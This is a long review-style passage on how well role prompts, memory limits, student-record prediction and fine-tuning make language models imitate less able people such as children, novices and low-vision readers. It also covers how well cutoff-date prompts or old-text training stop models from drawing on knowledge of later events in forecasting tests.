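A language model writes one token at a time, using its weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is given the text so far. A role prompt adds a few words to the start of that text. This can change the probabilities a lot, but it doesn't change the weights or what they encode. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt as setting the initial conditions of a simulation. If the text begins as a conversation with a three-year-old, the model continues it with the sort of thing three-year-olds say in its training data.

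Instructions can easily change a model's tone, because a solution can begin with "Hello!" and call the problem a puzzle without affecting the answer. Getting the model to make a child's mistakes is harder, because it has to predict where a child would go wrong and then write the wrong step, even though training has made the right one more probable. Developers also train models to be correct and helpful, which makes mistakes even less likely, as Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACHIMI-II*, a study of simulated students.

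For example, the small model that worked on a polynomial in the role of a kindergartener planned to "make the tone childish but the math precise". It tried a number for each answer option, found the right factor, and presented the sum as a game. A model's written working isn't always a reliable guide to how it reached an answer, but the answer here was correct.

### Exam questions above the role's level

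*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* measures how often this happens. The researchers collected 1,568 multiple-choice questions, 392 at each of four levels: elementary school, intermediate school, high school and A-level (the British exams pupils usually take at 18). Three small open models answered them in six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher.

In-role accuracy is the share of correct answers on questions at or below the role's level, and above-role accuracy is the share on questions above it. For a middle-school student, the elementary and intermediate questions are in-role and those at the other two levels are above-role. A good stand-in should have high in-role accuracy and low above-role accuracy. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent right.

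The researchers tried eight kinds of prompt. The table gives the results for six of them, as percentages averaged over the roles.

| Prompt | Gemma above-role | Gemma in-role | Qwen above-role | Qwen in-role | OLMo above-role | OLMo in-role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 93.1 | 81.1 | 88.1 |
| Guess at random if too hard | 66.7 | 89.6 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 78.6 | 87.7 |
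| Use no knowledge beyond the role | 51.9 | 87.4 | 65.1 | 92.7 | 80.5 | 88.7 |
| Answer "idk" if too hard | 37.2 | 78.8 | 43.4 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 87.8 |
| Injection | 49.8 | 87.0 | 52.7 | 87.3 | 24.9 | 51.1 |
| Injection with syllabus | 56.8 | 87.9 | 46.4 | 87.9 | 37.3 | 68.4 |

When given only a role, the models correctly answered 81 to 90 percent of the questions above that role's level. Their overall scores were almost the same in every role and close to their scores with no role. Two larger Gemma models had similarly flat scores, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

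The models were told to guess on questions above the role's level, which meant picking an option without checking whether it was correct. Guessing on every such question would have produced a score of about 25 percent, but the models scored 67 to 79 percent. They may have treated some of the harder questions as within the role's level, or their knowledge of the right answer may have influenced their guesses.

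Allowing "I don't know" as an answer cut above-role accuracy to 37 percent for Gemma and 43 percent for Qwen, but hardly changed OLMo's. Only injection, the researchers' own method, had a large effect on OLMo. It combines strict rules with a prewritten start to the model's reasoning, which the model then continues. This text states that the model can't do questions beyond its role and won't try to understand them. With injection, OLMo's above-role accuracy fell to 25 percent, but its in-role accuracy also fell, from 88 to 51 percent. Adding a description of what the role should know restored some of the accuracy on both kinds of question.

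### Declining to answer

The researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether a model tried a question and failed or didn't answer. A model that declines 60 of 100 hard questions and gets 36 of the other 40 right scores 36 percent, the same as a pupil who tries all 100 and gets 36 right.

A teacher might learn from the pupil's 64 wrong answers that the class adds fractions incorrectly, but could not learn this from the model's 60 refusals. If the test no longer allowed "I don't know", the pupil would still score about 36, but the model might go back to 90. The model scores lower because it refuses questions it classifies as too hard for the role, even when it can solve them.

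The study also includes no real pupils. Its targets are school levels, which real children don't follow so neatly. They know some things their class hasn't covered and get plenty of easier questions wrong, so a model with perfect in-role accuracy and no correct answers above its role would be very unlike a real child.

### Norwegian pupils and a memory limit

Balog and Bakken compared role-prompted models with real pupils, who scored far lower on the reading test. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made little difference. The researchers also told two models to play a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7 percentage points of the pupils' average, but Llama 3.3 still scored 28 points above it.

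Their remedy was to limit what the model could remember of the text. It works in two steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes down a small number of facts from it.
2. The researchers remove the text, and the model answers using only those facts.

In the first version, the model notes up to four facts before seeing any questions, like a child who reads a text once. In the second, it sees a question first and notes up to two facts that seem relevant. The limits of four and two facts come from psychologists' estimates of how many items people can hold in mind. The prompt still asks the model to act like a fifth-grader, but removing the text restricts the model from the outside.

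The table gives the range across six models. The last column is the correlation between how hard each question was for the stand-ins and how hard it was for the pupils.

| Stand-in | Size of gap in average score, points | Match in question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.41 |
| Role prompt | 26.9–29.8 | 0.24–0.33 |
| Four facts, noted before the questions | 3.1–12.9 | 0.22–0.38 |
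| Two facts, noted after seeing the question | 22.6–28.1 | 0.29–0.46 |

The first version nearly closed the gap for the best models and gave a realistic spread of scores, with some simulated pupils doing much better than others. But it matched the difficulty of individual questions less well than random guessing did. Guessing probably does so well because a guesser often gets a true-or-false question right but rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes, and real pupils also found the tick-box questions much harder. Even the best result, 0.46, is only slightly above what a stand-in can get from the question format alone.

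Balog and Bakken also tried keeping four facts chosen at random from a list of twelve, instead of the four that the model picked as most important. This worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from how many facts the model loses, not from losing the ones a child would forget. They don't claim that the method reproduces how children read. A school could use it to estimate a class's average score, but not to find the questions that children will struggle with.

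### Simulated novices thinking aloud

The way a simulated pupil works through a problem can also reveal that it is not a real one. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used recordings of ten students who talked while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The recordings contained 630 utterances. After each one, the student attempted a step and the software marked the attempt. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to act as a novice and produce the next utterance. They gave it the student's previous utterance, either alone or with the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

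The simulated novices were too wordy and too fluent. When one student had said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a full solution that began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step". When another asked for a second hint, the model explained every step to the answer.

To measure this, the researchers converted each utterance into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The model's utterances followed on from the previous text much more closely than the students' did, and the difference doubled when the model had more context. Extra context made the simulated utterances only slightly more similar to the real ones (from 0.16 to 0.19, where 1 means the same meaning). Part of the difference in coherence could come from length, since a long reply has more chances to repeat the subject of the problem. But students rarely restated the problem this way,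 so the repetition is itself unrealistic.

The model also had to estimate the probability that the student would get the next step right. The students succeeded about 36 percent of the time, but the model's average estimate was 69 percent with little context and 83 percent with more. When the model made yes-or-no predictions, it overestimated the students less but was still poor at identifying which steps they would get right.

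Borchers and colleagues used a deliberately simple prompt and one set of ten students, so better prompts or other subjects might give better results. They got similar results with WizardLM-2, a smaller open model. A teacher who prepared a lesson with these simulated novices would expect students to explain their reasoning clearly and would probably move too fast.

### Simulated low vision

Some designers hope to use role prompts to find out what people with low vision can see. In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people with low vision to describe up to 25 pictures and answer six multiple-choice questions about each. The participants got 60 percent of the questions right on average, but their scores ranged from 0 to 99 percent. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, simulate each participant and measured how often it gave the same answer as the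 participant.

| What the prompt contained | Agreement with participants |
|---|---|
| Role of a sighted assistant | 0.59 |
| Role with an unspecified visual impairment | 0.59 |
| The participant's diagnosis or description of their sight | 0.59 |
| Example answers without any description of their sight | 0.59 |
| Description of their sight and one example, at best | 0.70 |
| Role of a blind assistant, with no picture | 0.35 |

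The model with an unspecified impairment still got 92 percent of the questions right. A model that is nearly always right will agree with a participant about as often as the participant is right, so 0.59 is roughly the agreement to expect if the role has no effect. Without the picture, the "blind" assistant answered "I can't tell" every time, which matched the answers of participants who could see very little but not those of the other participants.

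A single example worked best when it included both the participant's description of a picture and their multiple-choice answers. Showing the model nine examples instead of one did not significantly improve the results. The model's descriptions also became more hesitant when it had an example to follow.

A much cruder method might do as well. Someone could use a participant's example to guess either that this person sees everything or that they will always answer "I can't tell". The published averages and spreads imply that choosing the better of these two guesses for each participant would give an agreement of at least about 0.7. One example would often, though not always, lead to the better choice. The rise from 0.59 to 0.70 may therefore have come mainly from the example revealing how much a person could see.

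### Fifty-six readers and a simple rule

In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) tested role prompts against simple rules of this kind. The main test used published measurements of 56 readers with low vision, including their letter acuity (the smallest letters they could identify on an eye chart) and their reading limit (the smallest print in which they could read sentences). The two often differ. Someone with damage to the centre of the retina may recognise single letters but be unable to read a sentence printed at the same size.

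For each reader, Chen told a model the person's letter acuity, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis, then asked it to copy 24 sentences as that person would. Each sentence was shown clearly in a picture, and the prompt gave the supposed print size as a number. The model could always read the sentence, so it could fail only by pretending that it couldn't. The models included Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, all much newer than GPT-4o.

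The simple rule was to predict that each person's reading limit equals their letter acuity. Its predictions were off by about one and a half eye-chart lines on average. The three models copied every sentence when given no role, but when asked to act as a particular reader, they stopped at some point, usually at the acuity stated in the prompt. Gemini stopped within one line of that acuity for 50 of the 56 readers. Gemini and Claude were slightly less accurate than the rule at predicting the real limits, and GPT-6 Sol was about as accurate.

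The prompt contained enough information for better predictions. A linear regression, a simple statistical formula, used the same three facts to predict who would read worse than their acuity suggested. Its predictions correlated with the real differences at 0.38. The models' predictions correlated at 0.20 at most, and the true correlation could easily have been zero. Giving the models an example of sentences the person could and couldn't read lowered their error, but no more than a rule using the same example did.

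A second test compared telling models about blur with blurring the photos they saw. People had named objects in photos at eight levels of blur. Fourteen models then named the objects, either from the blurred photos or from clear photos with a prompt giving the visual acuity that matched the blur. At the strongest blur, people did no better than chance, but models given the clear photos and the prompt still got 84 to 98 percent right. Blurring the photos lowered every model's accuracy, and for seven models the drop was about as large as people's.

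Chen also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the object from the internal activity of three open models. The probes did so equally well with or without the description of blur, so the description left the visual information intact, much as a role prompt leaves mathematical knowledge intact. Real blur removed most of the information about the object.

Real blur is also only a partial solution. Chen filtered the reading test to match each person's acuity and contrast sensitivity. This gave roughly the right group average in most models, but its predictions for individual readers were one to two chart lines less accurate than the simple rule's. The filter couldn't reproduce damage that those two measurements don't detect.

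### Colour blindness and subtitles

Results were similar when models played other groups of people. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) found that models could explain colour blindness but still answered as if they had normal colour vision. Newer models do change their answers. Chen asked them to play a person with one of three types of colour blindness and arrange 15 coloured caps by hue, once for each of 60 layouts. Gemini's arrangements matched the assigned type in 37 layouts and Claude's in 44, but when playing a red-blind person, both usually produced the arrangement typical of green-blind people. When Chen changed the colours in the picture instead of assigning a role, the models got 54 to 59 layouts right.

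Role prompts also failed to reproduce a difference between groups of subtitle viewers. All 19 deaf or hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers. The simulated viewers in both groups always preferred two lines. Checking only the deaf and hard-of-hearing group would have shown a perfect match, even though the models also preferred two lines when given no role.

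### Predicting a person instead of playing one

The same models did much better when Chen asked them to estimate how other people would answer. Their estimates of how much blur reduces people's accuracy were 80 to 98 percent of the real loss. They also estimated fairly well how often visual illusions fool adults, though the illusions rarely fooled the models themselves. However, group estimates don't show how any one person would respond, and some of the estimates were badly wrong.

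Jiang and colleagues turned this kind of prediction into a method for simulating individual students. It gives the model a record of the student's earlier answers and asks, in the third person, what this student will do next. It has four steps:

1. The model summarises the student's record and adds a similar invented student profile for background, such as confidence and motivation.
2. It predicts what the student can do on the next question, including any mistake they are likely to make.
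3. A fixed program turns the prediction into rules, such as "make one error at this step".
4. The model writes an answer that follows the rules.

In one example problem, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The 600 metres take 50 minutes, so the average speed is 12 metres a minute. The student who answered it had a weak record on word problems, and the method predicted an answer of 12.5, the average of the two speeds. The student did get the question wrong, but three versions of role prompting all produced the correct answer, 12.

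The next table divides the students on each test into thirds by their real scores and gives the percentage of questions that each third got right, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Real students | Role prompt | Prediction from record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese third-grade maths | 74 / 85 / 93 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 74 / 84 / 92 |
| Eedi maths questions | 34 / 58 / 81 | 59 / 59 / 59 | 42 / 61 / 75 |
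| Brazilian school-leaving science exam | 22 / 39 / 61 | 83 / 83 / 83 | 15 / 39 / 68 |

The plain role prompt had no information about individual students, so the model couldn't tell them apart. But even with each student's record added, role prompts gave scores of 78 to 82 percent on the Brazilian exam. The full method came close to the real average of 39 percent on that exam because of its prediction step. When the researchers removed only that step, the simulated average rose from 38 to 80 percent. Role prompts don't always make models score too high, though, since the simulated children in the Chinese test did much worse than the real ones.

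Matching scores is easier than predicting individual answers. On the Chinese test, the method predicted whether a student would get a question right with 75 percent accuracy. Predicting that every student would get every question right would have been 83 percent accurate, because that was the students' average score. On the other two tests, the method did slightly better than this kind of blanket guess.

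The method also reproduced more of the mistakes that students made in real tutoring conversations. A simulated mistake counted as a match if an AI judge gave it the same labels as the real one for the kind of knowledge involved, the step where it occurred and its cause. In two sets of conversations, the method matched 32 and 57 percent of real mistakes, compared with 17 and 11 percent for the best role prompt. But the published figures imply that only about a quarter of the method's mistakes in the second set matched a real one.

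The method needs a record of the student's earlier work, so it suits a tutoring company better than a researcher with no data on the target. The record seems to matter, because GPT-4.1 also predicted students' success in the chemistry study, with little history, and its predictions were far too optimistic. Chen found a similar benefit from examples. When models were given ten of a viewer's choices about subtitles, they predicted the other twenty with 72 to 76 percent accuracy. A simple statistical predictor got 74 percent from the same ten choices, and adding a description of the viewer didn't help.

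### Roles that models have read about

Some role prompts have worked without any data on individuals. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, but most children from about four realise that Maxi doesn't know the chocolate was moved.

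The simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language as their supposed age increased. GPT-4 generally followed real development more closely than GPT-3.5, though it was too accurate in some conditions, especially when the prompt contained a transcript of a real child instead of an age. The researchers compared these results with published findings about children in general, so they couldn't check whether the mistakes matched those of particular children.

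Children's answers on this test may be unusually easy to imitate because psychologists have written a great deal about it, including the age at which children start to pass. In one version of the experiment, the model explained the theory before playing the child. Chen found something similar with illusions. When Gemini played a young adult, its errors rose from 20 to 84 percent of the human effect, though the same role barely changed the other two models' answers. Chen argues that a role can produce a human mistake when the model already has information about which mistake people make. A designer testing a new product can't count on the model having that information, because nobody has yet written about how people use the product.

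A model imitating a less able group may also make different mistakes from the ones that group makes. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), one type of error accounted for 46 percent of the simulated students' errors but 25 percent of the real students'. When the simulated students were meant to struggle more, their errors became more varied but less like real ones. In the simulated classrooms of Acquaye and colleagues, the wrong answers also did not match real students' well. Most models that were weaker at maths produced better simulations there, perhaps because some of their difficulty was real.

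### Fine-tuning on real answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on answers from the people it will stand in for. This changes the model's weights, so it no longer depends only on an instruction to act less able. *PS²* (2026), a study of simulating different levels of skill, describes how Zelikman and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to reproduce students' answers and response times. Balog and Bakken mention that Sonkar and colleagues (2024) taught models to make common algebra mistakes.

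Fine-tuning needs many real answers, and so far it has reproduced scores better than behaviour. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) simulated students at several ability levels to estimate how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The estimated question difficulties correlated encouragingly with the real ones, but the data sets were fairly small. The researchers consider the method useful for low-stakes trials of questions, but not yet reliable enough to replace real students in formal exams.

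## Language models told to ignore what they know about later events

Some role prompts tell a model to act as if the date were earlier, instead of as if it were less skilled. Researchers use these prompts to test forecasting, because a forecaster must not already know what happened. A language model asked in 2026 to predict the 2024 American presidential election may recall the winner from its training data.

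Researchers who don't want to wait for future events can test a model on past events from after its knowledge cutoff, a condition that Li and colleagues call true ignorance. Few such events exist for new models because their cutoffs are recent, and a fair comparison of several models needs events later than all their cutoffs. Investors have the further problem that they need many years of market history to tell a good trading method from a lucky one, and a current model's training data covers most of those years.

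Simulated ignorance means telling a model to use only what people knew before a certain date. This would let researchers test its forecasting on past events whose outcomes it has learned. The model works as a stand-in for one that never learned those outcomes only if it forecasts no better than that model would.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give probabilities, which researchers often grade with the Brier score:

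B = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate the probability of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by 1 January 2024. It answered 4 percent, and there was no ceasefire, so the score was (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016. If there had been one, the score would have been (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216.

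The model's written reasoning gave 10 to 20 percent as a starting point, based on earlier wars. A forecast of 15 percent would have scored 0.0225. The model may have gone lower because its training data covered 2023, but many people without hindsight also thought a ceasefire was unlikely. Leaked knowledge can only be detected in averages over many questions.

### Nine models and a cutoff of January 2023

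Li and colleagues gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so all nine had probably seen them. The answers to another 276 became known after the latest cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, before any of the answers were known.

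If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done as badly on the older questions as on the newer ones. It closed only 48 percent of the gap between the two. The average Brier score on the older questions was still about 0.07 better, so the models kept some of the ability the instruction was meant to remove.

The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions, leaving a gap of 0.010, but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. The gaps before the instruction were therefore roughly 0.11 and 0.17, so the models had known a good deal about the business outcomes too. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress. Each of the six subjects probably had only 30 or 40 older questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

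The researchers also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o then checked the reasoning for facts from after the cutoff and found none in more than 98 percent of cases. In a sample of 36, its verdicts matched a human's 94 percent of the time. Yet the gap between older and newer questions grew slightly.

A model's knowledge of an outcome can affect its forecast even when its reasoning never mentions the outcome. To forecast the war in Ukraine, for example, a model has to choose which earlier wars to compare it with and how far to adjust from their average. If its training data include what happened, it may make choices that lead to that result. Some leaks were much easier to spot, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. It wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application and answered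 100 percent.

### Whether harder questions explain the gap

Because the older and newer questions were different, Li and colleagues checked whether the newer ones were harder. They used the predictions that human forecasters on Metaculus made in the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. The researchers compare this with a gap of 0.13 for the models. That appears to be the gap without the instruction, but even the smallest average gap they report with the instruction, 0.064, is about six times the human difference.

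Some gap could remain even if the instruction worked perfectly, for another reason that the human scores can't rule out. A model that obeyed the instruction would answer every question as if it were January 2023, so it would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead for the older questions and at least two years ahead for the newer ones. The people on Metaculus had up-to-date news for both.

The researchers' best check avoids this problem by asking two models the same questions about the last three months of 2024. They list GPT-5.1's cutoff as September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's as January 2025, so only DeepSeek should have known the answers. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Greater forecasting skill is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's better score, because it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21) on questions that neither model could know the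 answers to.

The weak point is DeepSeek's cutoff. Li and colleagues give it as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no published cutoff for this model, so they measured one with dated financial facts. By that measure, its knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter as GPT-5's. If the same is true of news, neither model's knowledge included the answers, and something else caused the difference.

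But news may be different, because a model can learn that a war has ended without learning that month's share prices. Qian and colleagues also tested slightly different versions of both models. The dates given by Li and colleagues have some further support, because GPT-5.1's scores suddenly got worse in September 2024 and DeepSeek's in January 2025, which is hard to explain by the difficulty of the questions. But Li and colleagues give neither the number of questions in the two-model comparison nor a margin of error, so the difference of 0.068 could partly be chance.

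Published cutoffs are an unreliable basis for any such test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, and they recommend using its release date as the limit. A model's knowledge can also end before the stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on the financial facts fell to chance for those dated after the middle of 2021.

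### The same facts with and without a date

Qian and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they put the same questions to each model with and without a date. The questions covered 2,226 American facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each one, the model chose from several possible values and labelled its answer as already known or as a prediction. In the version with a date, they told the model to assume that it was the last day of the previous month.

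The accuracy scores leave out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27 percent on the remaining facts. The table shows the accuracy of four large models as percentages.

| Model | Said it knew, no date | Said it knew, with date | Correct, no date | Correct, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 1 | 76 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 4 | 43 | 44 |
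| Llama 3.3 | 63 | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 | 46 | 44 | 43 |

When told an earlier date, three of the models almost stopped claiming to know about later events, but none of the models became noticeably less accurate. Told that it was the end of December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "predicted" the correct one, $55.51. In a test of a trading method, this would have counted as a successful forecast.

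Researchers can't fix this by keeping only the facts that a model labels as unknown. Of the facts GPT-5 labeled that way, it still got 75 percent right when they dated from before the end of its measured knowledge, compared with 33 percent for later facts.

The date had no effect on accuracy here, whereas a similar instruction closed almost half the gap in Li and colleagues' study, possibly because the two scores measure different things. If a model lowers its probability for a known outcome from 95 to 75 percent, its Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625, but it would still pick the same answer in a multiple-choice test. The instruction may therefore make models less confident without changing which outcome they rate most likely. Neither study tested this directly.

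### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about events after a certain date seems to work better when the question is directly about the thing it should ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o on three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer wanted | Average success |
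|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that later changed | Who is the American president? (cutoff 2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| A word that gained a new meaning | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games until 2021. To answer it correctly, the model has to disregard both the delay and its cause. The outcomes of forecasting questions also usually depend on later events that the questions don't name, so the 19.2 percent is the most relevant figure for forecasters.

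For facts and consequences, Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the cutoff instruction changed the model's answer. For word meanings, the new definition only had to be closer to the old sense than the model's usual definition was. A model can meet either standard without being ignorant of anything. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model whose knowledge was supposed to end in 2020 was asked whether El Salvador accepts Bitcoin as legal tender. Its answer, "No", counts as a success, even though it first wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on 9 June 2021 and then added that it had no information about events after 2020.

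Some of the expected answers depend on knowledge from after the cutoff. One question, with a cutoff of 2010, asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected answer is Morocco, the original host, but African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011, so a model that knew nothing of events after 2009 could only guess.

The success rates also depend heavily on the details of the test, so they shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of a model. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on 14 percent of the consequence questions with one of their prompts. Asai and colleagues used the same prompt and definition of success but got 57 percent. Their test offered four possible answers instead of two and included only questions that all their models got right without a cutoff. On direct facts, GPT-4o's success rate was lower in Asai and colleagues'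 test, at 65 percent compared with 86 percent in Gao and colleagues' test.

Better prompts help somewhat. On a stricter measure, which required the model to choose the one answer that fits the cutoff, Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 51 percent on consequences. Its score rose to 65 percent when it first wrote a sentence restating its cutoff, and to 66 percent when it also wrote a sentence about relevant earlier facts.

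The two sentences together had a larger effect on Llama 3.3 in a test with 900 historical events, raising its average success rate from 72 to 90 percent. The cutoff was in the same year as the event or up to nine years earlier, and the model had to deny that the event had ever happened. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that answered "no" every time would have scored 100 percent.

### Why the studies disagree about reasoning models

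Gao and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were much better than two other models at ignoring the consequences of later events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 percent of the questions that tested this and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53 percent, compared with 13 to 20 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse. After the cutoff instruction, their three reasoning models, which also included DeepSeek-R1, had an average gap of 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six models.

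The different measures could explain this. Gao and colleagues reward a model for working out an answer that differs from what really happened. A reasoning model can infer that the answer should be 2020, because the Olympics take place every four years and the pandemic came after the cutoff. Information about the delay even helps, because it shows which answer to avoid.

Li and colleagues measure whether knowing the outcome improves a forecast. For that purpose, a model that avoids the true answer can't stand in for one that doesn't know it. Suppose an event seemed 50% likely beforehand and then happened. The table shows three possible forecasts.

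| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the outcome | 50% | 0.25 |
| Knows it and is influenced by it | 70% | 0.09 |
| Knows it and deliberately avoids it | 10% | 0.81 |

Only the first forecast shows how a forecaster who didn't know about the later events would do. But a test that counts changed answers would make the third look best.

The difference between the groups is also less certain than it looks. Gao and colleagues compared only two reasoning models with two others. Li and colleagues classed OpenAI's gpt-oss models as non-reasoning, although OpenAI released them as reasoning models. Reasoning models might also remember more outcomes, which would leave them with a larger gap even if they followed the instruction equally well.

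Asking an ordinary model to think step by step doesn't give it the same training. When Asai and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, its strict score on consequences fell from 51 to 25 percent. They suspect that writing out the reasoning brings up events from after the cutoff.

### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on old text, such as the 1913 model that Luo and colleagues built, don't need to be told to ignore later events. The 1913 model has 7.24 billion weights. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

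One way to test such a model is to measure the probability it assigns to descriptions of events. For both models, this probability falls around or after the cutoff, while a modern Llama model assigns later events no lower a probability than earlier ones.

Luo and colleagues also asked several date-limited models to explain historical events and give the year. The talkie model succeeded for 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff and none after it. The best version of the 1913 model succeeded for 6.2 percent before its cutoff and 0.1 percent after. The 0.1 percent figure is only weak evidence that the 1913 model is free of leaks, because the model also failed on most events before its cutoff.

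Some later information did leak into both models. The 1913 model gave answers about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to long-running publications catalogued under the year the series began, which let later volumes through the filter. Levine and colleagues report that talkie can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

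Old text is also hard to use well. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages performed only 30 percent as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription tools are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts. For conversation training, Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and chat with it, and an earlier version of talkie learned to answer in lists.

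To see how much training on old text reduces ability, talkie's developers trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing on modern web pages. The modern model did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, so about half of it had some other cause. The developers suspect poor transcription of the old text and a different mix of subjects. Because a model trained on old text differs from a modern one in more than the period it covers, weak forecasts from it don't show how well a modern model would forecast without hindsight.

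This problem is worse for the small models that finance researchers have built with more recent cutoffs. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) present their models' accuracy as a conservative lower limit on forecasting accuracy without leaked knowledge. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a similar series with yearly cutoffs in *DatedGPT*.

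Qian and colleagues tested models from both projects and from a third, all with about 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The models got 25 to 30 percent of the financial facts right, whether the facts came from before or after their cutoffs, and guessing would have scored about 27 percent. The models lack information about later events, but they also have almost none about earlier prices and interest rates. For now, someone testing a trading method has to choose between a capable model that may have memorized the answers and a much weaker model trained only on text from before the test period. The safest way to test a capable model is still to use only events from after its release.

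### Hassabis's 1911 test

Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has proposed testing an AI system that actually lacks knowledge of later events. Researchers would train the system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

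Telling a modern model that it is 1911 couldn't replace the training in this test, because the model was already trained on many explanations of relativity. Even if its derivation contained no facts from after 1911, nobody could tell whether the model had worked out the theory independently or reproduced it from those explanations.

Existing dated models are far too weak to pass. The 1913 model correctly answers 43 percent of a set of easy school science questions, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. A stronger model would need much more text, and Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become a bigger problem as the amount of text grows. A single physics article from after 1915 could reveal the answer. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have lacked good transcriptions of the physics that Einstein had read.

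In a similar but much smaller test, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python code and asked them to write new programs. The models solved only very simple problems. In one case, talkie received a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

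## AI agents and judges denied some inputs or actions

Restricting a model from outside is more like blindfolding a person than a role prompt is, because a model without a mouse can't click. Researchers have taken the mouse away from computer-use agents and compared them with blind people on the same tasks. They have also hidden texts from human and AI judges so that the judges can stand in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

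### Sixty tasks on a Windows laptop

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues chose 12 tasks in each of five categories: web browsing, system operations, document editing, media, and "workflow" tasks, which usually involve several programs. One task was to put a 10-inch frying pan in an online shopping cart, and another was to make a screen recording of a calculation and insert the video into a presentation. Each task had a definite end state, so the researchers could check whether a person or agent had finished it.

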